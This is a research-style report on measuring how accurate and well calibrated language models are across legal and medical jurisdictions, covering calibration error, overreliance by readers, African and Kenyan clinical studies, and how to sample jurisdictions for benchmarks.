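Over all 20,044 questions, the ECE of Imam's largest model was only 0.016. When he calculated it for each source separately and averaged the results, it was 0.035. The pooled figure was lower because overconfidence on some sources offset underconfidence on others. Overconfidence in one country could offset underconfidence in another in the same way. Suppose a model answers 500 British and 500 Kenyan questions, all with a confidence of 80 per cent, and gets 90 per cent of the British ones and 70 per cent of the Kenyan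 ones right. The ECE would be 0.10 for each country and zero for the two together.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which a model was slightly underconfident overall but overconfident on cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression. It got four of those nine cases right, with an average confidence of 73 per cent.

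Imam's suite includes one legal source, a set of Swiss court rulings. The largest model predicted 78.7 per cent of them correctly, slightly fewer than the 79.3 per cent it would have got by always answering "no". Keeping the error rate within 5 per cent would mean accepting at most 1.5 per cent of its answers. A model can therefore be nearly 80 per cent accurate even when its confidence is nearly useless for deciding which answers to accept.

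Imam discloses that his company sells the models, that he trained almost every version only once, and that he had used the same questions to choose between versions. His results that are unfavorable to the product, such as the Swiss one, are more convincing than its overall score.

Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident in other languages, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. On a multilingual reading test, LLaMA3's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better in languages with more web pages (a rank correlation of 0.66). Evaluators should therefore report whether a model is overconfident or underconfident in each jurisdiction, since people may see a lawyer unnecessarily if its confidence is too low, or fail to see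 one when they need to if it is too high.

### Training that raises confidence without adding knowledge

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by training it on examples of requests and good replies, which is called instruction tuning. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instruction-tuned three small models and tested them before and after on the same questions in up to 42 languages.

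On one benchmark, tuning raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy from 33 to 37 per cent but worsened its calibration, increasing its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.32. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than a percentage point of accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.07. In Yoruba, which does not appear in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. However, Mistral-7B's calibration improved slightly on the other benchmark.

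Tuning a model on questions about well-covered places might similarly raise its confidence about places that don't appear in those questions, but nobody appears to have tested this. The models studied were also small and several years behind current assistants.

Huang and colleagues used label smoothing to reduce the problem, training the model to put slightly less than full probability on the correct answer. This lowered Gemma2-2B's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.04 with almost no loss of accuracy. Du and colleagues tried label smoothing on decision models and found no benefit.

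### What readers do with a confident answer

Good calibration protects users only if they can see the model's confidence and respond to it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The readers were much worse calibrated than the models and were often highly confident in wrong answers.

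Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how wording affects readers. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer exam questions in five languages and include an expression of certainty or doubt in each reply. They also recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

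| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on strongly worded openings | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The researchers treat the product as the risk that a reader relies on a wrong answer when it is strongly worded. The product doesn't account for how often a model uses strong wording, and GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese replies. But the hedges protected Japanese readers less than expected, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. A developer who tuned a model's hedging for English readers could misjudge its effect in other languages.

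Models seldom hedge unless prompted to, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. The study used trivia, where being wrong had no consequences beyond the game, so people might be more careful with answers about a dismissal or a prescription.

### Deciding which answers to withhold

The confidence threshold for accepting an answer should depend on the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as asking a lawyer, users should accept only answers with at least a 90 per cent chance of being right, because at 90 per cent the expected cost of an error (10 × 0.1 = 1) equals the cost of the lawyer. If the model is overconfident, answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence may be right only 80 per cent of the time, and the expected cost of accepting one is then twice the cost of the lawyer. Demir knows of no measured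 figure for these relative costs in legal research.

Caution can also lead a model to abstain when a correct answer is available. In Demir's test on American cases, the most cautious decision model chose a wrong holding on 30 per cent of the questions that had no correct option, compared with 38 per cent for the best text-generating model. But it abstained on 26 per cent of the questions that did have a correct option, while the text-generating models abstained on fewer than 8 per cent.

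Another safeguard is to accept an answer only when two different models agree, which halved the number of wrong citations in the same test. This could work much less well for poorly represented jurisdictions, where models may make the same error. The three models in the neuroradiology test all favoured American guidelines, so agreement between them would have been no evidence that the advice suited a French or Canadian patient.

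### How little evidence compares places

Most of this evidence comes from studies that vary the language of a question, not the jurisdiction it concerns. It doesn't show what happens to a model's confidence when a person asks in English about Kenyan law instead of British law.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering 750 trivia questions in English, then repeated the test with the questions translated into Marathi, a language of western India. He also used 201 new questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news, such as where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree-felling. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

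| Model and timing | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Local content made a large difference and translation made little. On the local questions, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, so confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways, so location may not explain the whole increase. The local questions may also be harder, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

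In law, the nearest thing to a direct comparison is a study of American courts by Dahl and colleagues, which found that calibration was worse on questions about lower courts than higher ones and that all four models tested were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but had an expected calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the less accurate PaLM 2. These models are old, but in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), too, the most accurate of 15 recent models was not the best calibrated.

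In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), models classified events from reports of armed conflict in Nigeria and Cameroon. Recalibration improved their Brier scores by an average of 17 per cent for Nigeria and 27 per cent for Cameroon, which suggests that their original confidence was less reliable for Cameroon. The paper mentions as a possible reason that some categories had fewer examples.

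Tests within a single country show that overconfidence is common, but not whether it is worse there than elsewhere. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 Indian contract disputes. Average stated confidence was between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Meta AI got 19 cases wrong, each with a stated confidence of at least 9. The prompt told the chatbots to rule like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their stated confidence. On Spain's exam for trainee specialists, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports confidence of 91 to 99 per cent for four open models that got 62 to 76 per cent of questions right. Skipping low-confidence questions did not improve their scores.

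Alrajeh's models were nearly as confident in fabricated citations as in correct answers, but the study did not report calibration separately for European and Saudi law. No published test appears to compare calibration across several countries' laws or clinical guidelines on matched questions.

### What a test by jurisdiction would need

Such a test would ask comparable questions about each place in one language, state the place and date in every question, and record confidence the same way each time. For each place and subject, the evaluator would report accuracy, average confidence, AUROC and the share of questions the model declined. The evaluator could summarise the results for practical use by setting a confidence threshold above which 95 per cent of answers to British questions are correct, applying it to Kenyan questions, and reporting how many answers pass and how many of those are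 wrong.

A model may be more overconfident about Kenya than about another country because the Kenyan questions are harder. Overconfidence puts Kenyan users at risk whatever its cause, so the overall figure for each country matters. To learn whether the country itself adds to the problem, the evaluator could compare subjects on which the model is equally accurate in both countries. If the model is still more overconfident about Kenya, difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation.

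Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 60 questions, spread evenly over five confidence levels from 55 to 95 per cent. Chance alone would produce an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.09. With 1,000 questions it would be about 0.02. An evaluator with 1,000 British questions and 60 Kenyan ones could easily mistake this gap for a difference in calibration between the countries, so the samples should be the same size.

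Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. If the key wrongly rejects five correct answers in every 100, measured accuracy falls by five points while confidence stays the same. This could exaggerate overconfidence about thinly represented jurisdictions, where keys are probably least reliable. At the rate Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate, a key for 500 questions would also take 250 to 500 hours of expert time for each jurisdiction.

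The test should also include questions on which local and foreign rules conflict. A model that gives a Kenyan worker Australia's 21-day limit may have learned that limit from hundreds of documents, so its confidence could be high even without evidence about Kenyan law. If these substitution errors have the highest confidence, raising the confidence threshold would remove correct answers with lower confidence before it removed the errors.

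## Compared with what: other places, local professionals or no help at all

Once an evaluator has measured a model's accuracy in a place, someone has to decide whether it is good enough to use there. Suppose a model answers 88 per cent of American primary care questions correctly and 74 per cent of comparable Kenyan ones. Its developer may consider this a failure because Kenyans get worse answers than Americans, while a nurse in rural Kenya may consider it an improvement because the only doctor she can ring would get 60 per cent right.

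They agree on the scores but apply different standards. The table adds two more standards to this invented example.

| Standard | Comparison | Verdict on the model in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed bar of correctness | 74% against a required 85% | Not good enough |
| Its own performance elsewhere | 74% against 88% in the United States | Worse |
| The local professional | 74% against 60% for the available doctor | Better |
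| The outcome for the person helped | 97% of patients recover with or without the model | No difference |

A fixed minimum standard protects people from a dangerous tool, however poor the local alternatives are. It should be higher where mistakes do more harm, so a tool that calculates children's doses should meet a stricter standard than one that explains how to register with a clinic.

The jurisdiction gap is the difference between a model's performance in one jurisdiction and its performance in another. The gap shows which users get worse service and may point to knowledge the developer could add. It doesn't show whether either score is adequate, and it would also shrink if the model got worse at American questions.

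A clinic choosing between the kinds of help available today most needs the comparison with local professionals. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than the local doctor, withholding it would leave patients with more mistakes. Critics can object that this comparison lets developers sell their least accurate tools to the places with the weakest health systems. That objection has more force against a developer who could cheaply make the tool as accurate there as it is elsewhere than against the clinic.

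Patients and litigants care most about outcomes, which also depend on whether anyone follows the advice. Outcomes are the hardest to measure, because most patients recover regardless of the model's answer.

### African exam questions and American ones

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 health questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 African countries, including about 3,900 multiple-choice exam questions written by experts. The researchers tested 30 models on these and on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

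GPT-4o did best on the African questions, getting 79 per cent right, but this was 8.9 percentage points below its score on the American ones. The gap was 5.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.5 points for Gemma-2B, the smallest model tested. Most models small enough to run on a clinic's own computer got between 40 and 60 per cent of the African questions right, and many of them would therefore fail a fixed pass mark.

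The two exams are not matched, so the drop is only a rough estimate of the jurisdiction gap. Models did better on specialties such as kidney disease and rheumatology than on paediatrics, obstetrics and infectious disease, so an exam with more questions on those last three would produce lower scores wherever it came from. Some of the African questions also have the same answer everywhere, such as a published example in which the correct diagnosis for a woman with HIV and progressive muscle weakness is polymyositis.

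Models scored higher on questions that named an African place, such as one mentioning a patient's recent trip to Uganda, than on the expert questions. Trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, which may explain why they were easier. An evaluator who wants to test local knowledge needs questions whose answers depend on the place, not questions that only mention it.

*AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025), an account of the project for Google, adds that more than half of the expert multiple-choice questions came from Nigeria, so the overall score reveals little about most of the other countries. Google also used the dataset to help train its medical model MedGemma, so a high score from that model would not show how it handles unfamiliar African questions. The reported scores come from experiments up to May 2025 and leave out all the current leading models.

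An older test shows why the choice of standard matters. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemini Ultra on 52 descriptions of patients from the TRINDs dataset. The model named the right disease 61.5 per cent of the time in English and 46.0 per cent in French. The English score would fall below most fixed pass marks, but it was significantly higher than that of the five highest scorers among seven experts in tropical and infectious disease, whether the researchers averaged the experts' scores or took the majority's answer.

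The experts could not look anything up, and many specialised in only a few diseases. At least one of the five usually knew the answer, so the group beat the model when one correct answer was enough. A hospital with several specialists to consult would therefore have less use for the model than a doctor working alone.

Asiedu and colleagues also changed the patients' location to San Francisco, which generally lowered the model's accuracy. They treated this as a fault in the model, but favouring another diagnosis may have been sensible, because a tropical disease is less likely there.

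### A Nigerian test with no health workers in it

Nigerian community health workers decide every day whether to refer a patient with a fever immediately, refer them the same day or treat them at the clinic. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this decision, using 200 fictitious patients generated from statistics on 1,200 real visits to health centres in Oyo State.

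| Model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% |

The last two scores reflect how the replies were formatted. Software looked for one of three exact labels, and these models wrote out clinical reasoning without giving a label. The test also cut off replies at 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the models may have run out of room. The researchers read 20 of each model's unlabelled replies and found appropriate diagnoses and advice in them.

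All six models nevertheless got a perfect safety score. A model lost safety points only if it chose to treat an emergency patient at the clinic, so a reply without a label counted as safe. A program that always answered "refer now" would have sent every child with simple malaria to hospital, but it would also have had a perfect safety score. Because half of the patients were emergencies, it would have been 50 per cent accurate, which beats four of the six models.

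The paper's corresponding author founded Iyawo, a clinical tool that runs on Claude Sonnet, which ranked first. He discloses this and reports no financial relationship with Anthropic. One author set all the correct answers, and no physicians independently reviewed them. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the paper lists 47 malaria patients whom the clinic should treat but gives a total of only 40 patients in that category.

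Gabriel and colleagues conclude that clinically engineered systems with WHO guidelines built in outperform general-purpose models. Their test can't support this, because all six models received the same prompt and none had the guidelines' text. No health workers took the test, so we can't tell whether 67.5 per cent would improve on current practice in Oyo State.

### Models and clinicians in Rwanda and Kenya

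*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares models with local professionals, which the Nigerian test does not do. In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about patients like those they see. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings, and general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers to most of them. Five models answered the same questions.

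Six senior Rwandan doctors graded the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of the local context. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the graders could not resolve their disagreements. Every model scored significantly higher than the clinicians, and Gemini 2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners.

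Four of the models scored about 0.15 points lower when the exchange was in Kinyarwanda, but still scored above the clinicians. They therefore had a small language gap and a large advantage over local professionals. The fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

The clinicians stood in for a telephone advice service that does not yet exist. A health worker in a Rwandan village may have nobody to ask, so a model could be useful to her even if it were somewhat worse than a general practitioner. But the nurses rejected recordings that were inaudible or lacked important details, and real questions often lack details. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record actual consultations in two other Rwandan districts.

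*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Kenya. The study sampled 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses, such as a newborn with signs of infection. Fifty-one Kenyan medical graduates and five models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, answered them. Six family physicians rated the answers without being told who had written them.

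| Average rating out of 5 | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Contains nothing irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

Of the 51 clinicians, 27 had less than a year's professional experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because junior doctors do much of this work in Kenya's public clinics, which makes them a fair standard for those clinics but not for Kenyan medicine in general. The models' lead might be much smaller against the physicians who did the grading.

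The two groups also had different tasks. The clinicians were asked to advise a nurse and could assume that she knew the basics. The models were each instructed to answer as "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya" and to draw on local guidelines where appropriate. The clinicians' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A longer answer has more room for warnings and alternative diagnoses, so length probably accounts for part of the difference in omissions. The graders may also have recognized the models' answers by their length.

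The researchers acknowledge that the tasks were not equivalent. A fairer test would give both groups the same instructions, the same word limit and the same access to guidelines. However, the researchers also removed 231 of the clinicians' poor or incomplete answers from the full collection before drawing the sample, which favoured the clinicians.

Neither study included American or European questions, so neither shows whether the models did worse in Africa than elsewhere. Together with AfriMed-QA, they suggest that GPT-4o may be weaker on African medical questions than on American ones but still give better written advice than many clinicians available in Rwanda.

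### Whether a rating catches a wrong dose

A high average rating can hide the errors that matter in a thinly represented jurisdiction. Suppose 500 answers average 4.7 for following guidelines, but ten of them recommend a drug that local clinics don't stock. The average would fall by only about 0.05 if graders marked each of the ten down to 2, and not at all if they didn't notice the problem.

The Kenyan rating form had no separate item for doses and covered drug availability under a broad item on cultural, regional and resource-specific factors. Agreement between graders ranged from no better than chance to moderate (weighted kappas between −0.10 and 0.55). Kappa can be low simply because nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, but these values still give little assurance that two physicians would spot the same error.

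*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed records from Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health and found that nearly all the advice agreed with local guidelines. Yet 54 of the 115 harmful responses recommended an inappropriate drug, and six gave an incorrect or unsafe dose. An evaluator who checked only whether the advice followed guidelines would have missed most of these errors.

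Inappropriate advice often involved tests that the clinics could not perform or drugs that were not on local lists. But the reviewers marked only seven of 1,469 responses as unsuitable on a general question about the patient's circumstances and resources, so either such advice was rare or the question did not pick it up.

Local reviewers noticed some things that a foreign grader might have missed. For example, the model had flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent as abnormal, although this is an ordinary reading at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

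A checklist would be more reliable than a general rating. For each case, a local pharmacist or doctor could list the accepted drugs, their doses and whether clinics stock them, and graders could mark each item right or wrong. Evaluators could also plant errors in the answers to test the graders, as researchers have done with citations in American legal briefs. If graders give the same rating to a good answer and to a copy with double the correct dose, their ratings are not evidence that the doses are safe.

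Neither method is cheap. The Rwandan graders earned about $9 per question. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of that rate, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether better advice leads to better health. Their trial ran in 16 Penda clinics in and around Nairobi from April to July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there.

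The researchers randomly chose 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The tool used GPT-4o, instructed to follow Kenyan guidelines. It read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later.

A treatment failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the tool, and chance could explain any result whose interval includes 1.

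| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Notes record an appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Notes record an appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

Before adjustment, treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients treated with the tool and 2.0 per cent of those treated without it. The adjusted result favours the tool because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients treated with the tool and 401 of the others. The adjustment is reasonable, but the benefit needs confirmation because it appears only after adjustment.

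The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but not a small improvement. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest effect on hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Other factors may explain why better notes did not clearly help patients. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. They also often disregarded serious warnings. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, reviewers considered 92 per cent of the tool's advice safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, which left less room for improvement than in a poorly supervised clinic.

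An earlier study at Penda found a similar pattern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the tool group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

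Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the visits, and its grades showed a 22 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the physicians' grades. Evaluators who use a model as the grader may therefore overestimate the benefit.

Every patient in both studies saw a clinical officer. The results do not show what happens when someone consults a chatbot because no clinic is nearby, or uses a general chatbot that has no instructions to follow Kenyan guidelines.

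### The argument from access

Supporters of legal chatbots often argue that a model doesn't have to match a lawyer to be worth using. Their argument has four premises:

- Many people with legal problems have no lawyer.
- For these people, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all.
- An imperfect answer is better than no answer.
- People notice the chatbot's errors, or the errors do little harm.

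If all four are true, people in a thinly represented jurisdiction should use the chatbot even if it serves Californians better.

Many people lack a lawyer but may still have other help. A dismissed worker in Britain can contact Acas, and one in Kenya can complain to a labour officer. Unions, law centres and official websites also explain common rules. A chatbot should be compared with whatever the person would otherwise have used, which may be a neighbour's guess in one place and a good advice service in another.

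Whether an imperfect answer is better than none depends on what people would do without it. In this invented example, 100 people in each of two places have a valid claim and a short deadline. Those who ask a chatbot believe whatever it tells them.

| Out of 100 people | Well-covered place | Thinly represented place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the right deadline | 90 | 60 |
| Chatbot gives a deadline that is too early, so they still claim in time | 5 | 10 |
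| Claim in time with the chatbot | 95 | 70 |
| Claim in time with no help | 50 | 50 |
| Claim in time after using an advice service | 80 | 80 |

The chatbot helps in both places if the alternative is no help at all. In the thinly represented place it does worse than the advice service, so if a government closed the service because chatbots had done well abroad, ten more people in every 100 would miss the deadline. If 75 in every 100 people there would have claimed in time without help, perhaps because frightened workers act quickly, the chatbot would be worse than no help.

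Dahl et al. and Curran et al. both warn that uneven errors may widen the justice gap, the difference between the legal help people need and the help they get. In the example, people in the two places start out equally likely to claim in time, but when both use the chatbot, those in the thinly represented place are 25 percentage points less likely to do so. This difference is a reason to measure the benefit in each place separately and to spend more on improving the model where it is weakest. It does not by itself justify withholding the chatbot from people in the thinly represented place, because they would be worse off without it.

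The gap can also widen within a country, between people who have lawyers and people who don't. A company's lawyer can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but a tenant without a lawyer usually can't. Ordinary disputes seldom reach a supreme court, but the models in Dahl and colleagues' study were most accurate on supreme court cases. People without legal training are also more likely to ask questions based on false premises, which those models often failed to correct.

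The weakest of the four premises is that people notice errors. Most of the British incidents on Lee's tracker involved people or companies without a lawyer, who may not have realised that the citations were invented.

Even trained professionals miss errors. In the Penda records, clinicians adopted 58 per cent of the model's harmful recommendations at least in part, but acted on only 22 per cent of its beneficial ones. Beneficial advice was much more common, so it still reduced a risk in 118 records, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. Reviewers found no patient harmed as a result. A legal error may be harder to repair, since a court may have no power to extend a missed deadline.

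No published trial appears to have measured legal outcomes for people who were given a chatbot. Researchers could run one by randomly offering dismissed workers either a chatbot or the existing official guidance, then recording who claims in time and what they recover. They would have the first results within weeks in Australia, where the limit is 21 days, but in Kenya they would have to wait three years or instead ask workers what they believe the deadline is.

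## Which jurisdictions to test, and how many

A score describes only the jurisdictions tested, whichever standard the evaluator adopts. Most benchmarks include a jurisdiction because someone could easily write or collect questions about it. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) used six of the 20 jurisdictions for which it had court decisions. It left out the United States and Britain because their records lacked labels that software could turn into answers, India because its text mixed languages, and Germany because the field for a case's subject was empty.

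For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 legal and financial questions based on their own work, then used software to count the countries involved. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 questions on Chinese legal practice. It compares nine legal benchmarks, including itself, six of which are in Chinese.

Medical benchmarks are no more systematic. Tan and colleagues built CPGBench from guidelines in English, German and Chinese on official websites and guideline platforms. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, mostly machine-generated, with grading criteria by 262 physicians from 60 countries. National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes the 60 as countries where the physicians have practised, so the figure does not count the places the questions concern.

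| Benchmark | Places | How they came to be included |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 114 countries and territories, for law and finance together | Experts wrote about their own work |
| Multi-Legal-Bench | Six European countries | Usable court records |
| CrossLex | China, California, Germany | The researchers considered them representative |
| PLawBench, *TW-LegalBench*, NitiBench+ | China, Taiwan and Thailand, one each | Single-country projects |
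| HealthBench | No list of places; physicians from 60 countries | The physicians who took part |
| CPGBench | Nine countries and regions, two international bodies | Guidelines available online |
| GlobMed | No particular places; 20 languages | Translation of existing test sets |

Choosing places this way probably makes models look more reliable than they are. If a country has a searchable court registry or an online guideline library, its rules are also likely to appear in training data. PRBench has the widest coverage of any benchmark, but its 1,100 questions, if spread evenly, would come to fewer than ten per country. Research on automated grading is similarly concentrated, with US institutions contributing to 66 of the 134 studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026).

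### The average user, the average country or the worst-served place

Before choosing places, an evaluator has to decide whom the score should describe. In this invented example, two models answer questions about three countries.

| | Share of users | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| Medium country | 15% | 62% | 80% |
| Small country | 5% | 55% | 50% |
| **Average user** | | 84% | 82% |
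| **Average country** | | 69% | 71% |
| **Worst-served country** | | 55% | 50% |

Model Y is better for the average country, but Model X is better for both the average user and the worst-served country. Weighting countries equally therefore does not guarantee choosing the model that is better for the worst-served country.

A developer that wants to know how many wrong answers its model gives each day needs the average across users. A regional health body whose member states have equal votes may prefer the average across countries. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to offer everywhere needs to look at the jurisdictions where it performs worst.

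Weighting countries by their number of current users can give too little weight to those where answers are poor, because people there may stop asking. Weighting by population avoids this, though it includes many people who have never used a chatbot.

The lowest score in a long list also exaggerates how poorly the model does in its worst jurisdiction. Suppose a model is 70 per cent accurate in each of 50 jurisdictions, and the evaluator asks 20 questions about each. By chance alone, the lowest score would average about 46 per cent. An evaluator can avoid this by defining the group of concern in advance, such as the jurisdictions with the thinnest coverage, or by using half of the questions to find the lowest-scoring jurisdictions and the other half to measure them.

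### From a list of places to a sample

The sampling frame is the full list of jurisdictions to select from. The right unit depends on the subject, so law and medicine need different lists. For unfair dismissal, the unit is Great Britain, with Northern Ireland listed separately. For tenancy, it is New South Wales rather than Australia. For malaria treatment, India needs at least two entries. A list of United Nations member states would omit Hong Kong and Taiwan, which both have their own clinical guidelines in CPGBench.

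Federal countries can dominate a list of jurisdictions. If each American state counted as much as Kenya, the United States would have 50 chances of selection and Kenya one. To avoid this, the evaluator can draw countries first, then one or two states within each federal country selected.

Some law applies across borders. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on the right to water under international human rights law and found overall accuracy of about 50 to 57 per cent. An evaluator should report results on cross-border law separately, because counting one treaty again for every country that signed it would make the test look broader than it is.

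The evaluator next divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws places from each. Places could be grouped by legal family, main language, income, disease pattern or how well the training data covers them. Using four of these with three levels each would create 81 groups, more than most projects could fill. Training data coverage should come first, because the evaluator wants to measure its effect. A legal test might add language or legal family, and a medical test might add disease pattern. Income may add little once coverage is included, because richer places tend to produce more text.

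Within each group, the evaluator samples jurisdictions at random, oversampling those with thin coverage. In this hypothetical example, the list has 200 jurisdictions and the budget allows testing 50.

| Coverage | Places on the list | Share of users | Places drawn | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 70% | 8 | 85% |
| Moderate | 60 | 25% | 12 | 72% |
| Thin | 100 | 5% | 30 | 55% |

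A sample drawn in proportion to users would have included only two or three thinly covered places. This sample has 30, so the simple average of its 50 scores, 64 per cent, describes neither the average country nor the average user. Weighting each group by its total number of places gives 66 per cent for the average country. Weighting each group by its number of users gives 80 per cent for the average user, provided that accuracy within a group doesn't depend on how many users a place has.

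Some of the places drawn will be impractical to test, perhaps because no local lawyer is available or the government publishes nothing online. If the evaluator quietly replaces them with easier ones, the evaluator is again choosing places by convenience. Replacements should be drawn at random from the same group, and the report should list the places that dropped out. Models are probably least reliable on those places, so the results will still somewhat overstate reliability.

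### Objections to legal families

Comparative lawyers often sort legal systems into families. The two largest are common law, which follows the English tradition of relying on judges' decisions, and civil law, which is organised around codes. Many places fit neither label well, including Scotland, Quebec and South Africa, which combine the two. Kenya has English-style courts but also recognises customary and Islamic marriages, so a question about dismissal from a job and one about divorce could fall under different legal families.

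An evaluator can assign a legal family to each subject instead of each country, or create a group for mixed systems. Customary rules may be unwritten and differ between communities, so the answer key may have to rely on local experts instead of documents. Evaluators need to report results on those questions separately.

Ovcharov grouped his countries partly by language, but acknowledges that a lawyer would look at each country's legal family, the roles of its courts and which foreign courts they cite. Czech and Polish are closely related languages, but a judgment of the Czech Constitutional Court and one from a Polish district court are different kinds of document. Among documents with the same correct label, he found that accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on the level of the court.

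He also tested whether examples from one country help with another. Seven models had to name the type of court that had issued a decision, after seeing three worked examples. Replacing local examples with Ukrainian ones lowered scores by 13.8 points on Polish decisions but only 2.0 on French ones, although Polish is much closer to Ukrainian. This is probably because France's court categories match Ukraine's better than Poland's do, but five countries and two tasks are too few to be sure.

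Ovcharov proposes a better comparison. Germany, Austria and Switzerland have separate legal systems but share German, so testing all three in that language would show how the law affects reliability. Switzerland's highest court publishes in German, French and Italian, so testing its decisions in each language would show how language affects it.

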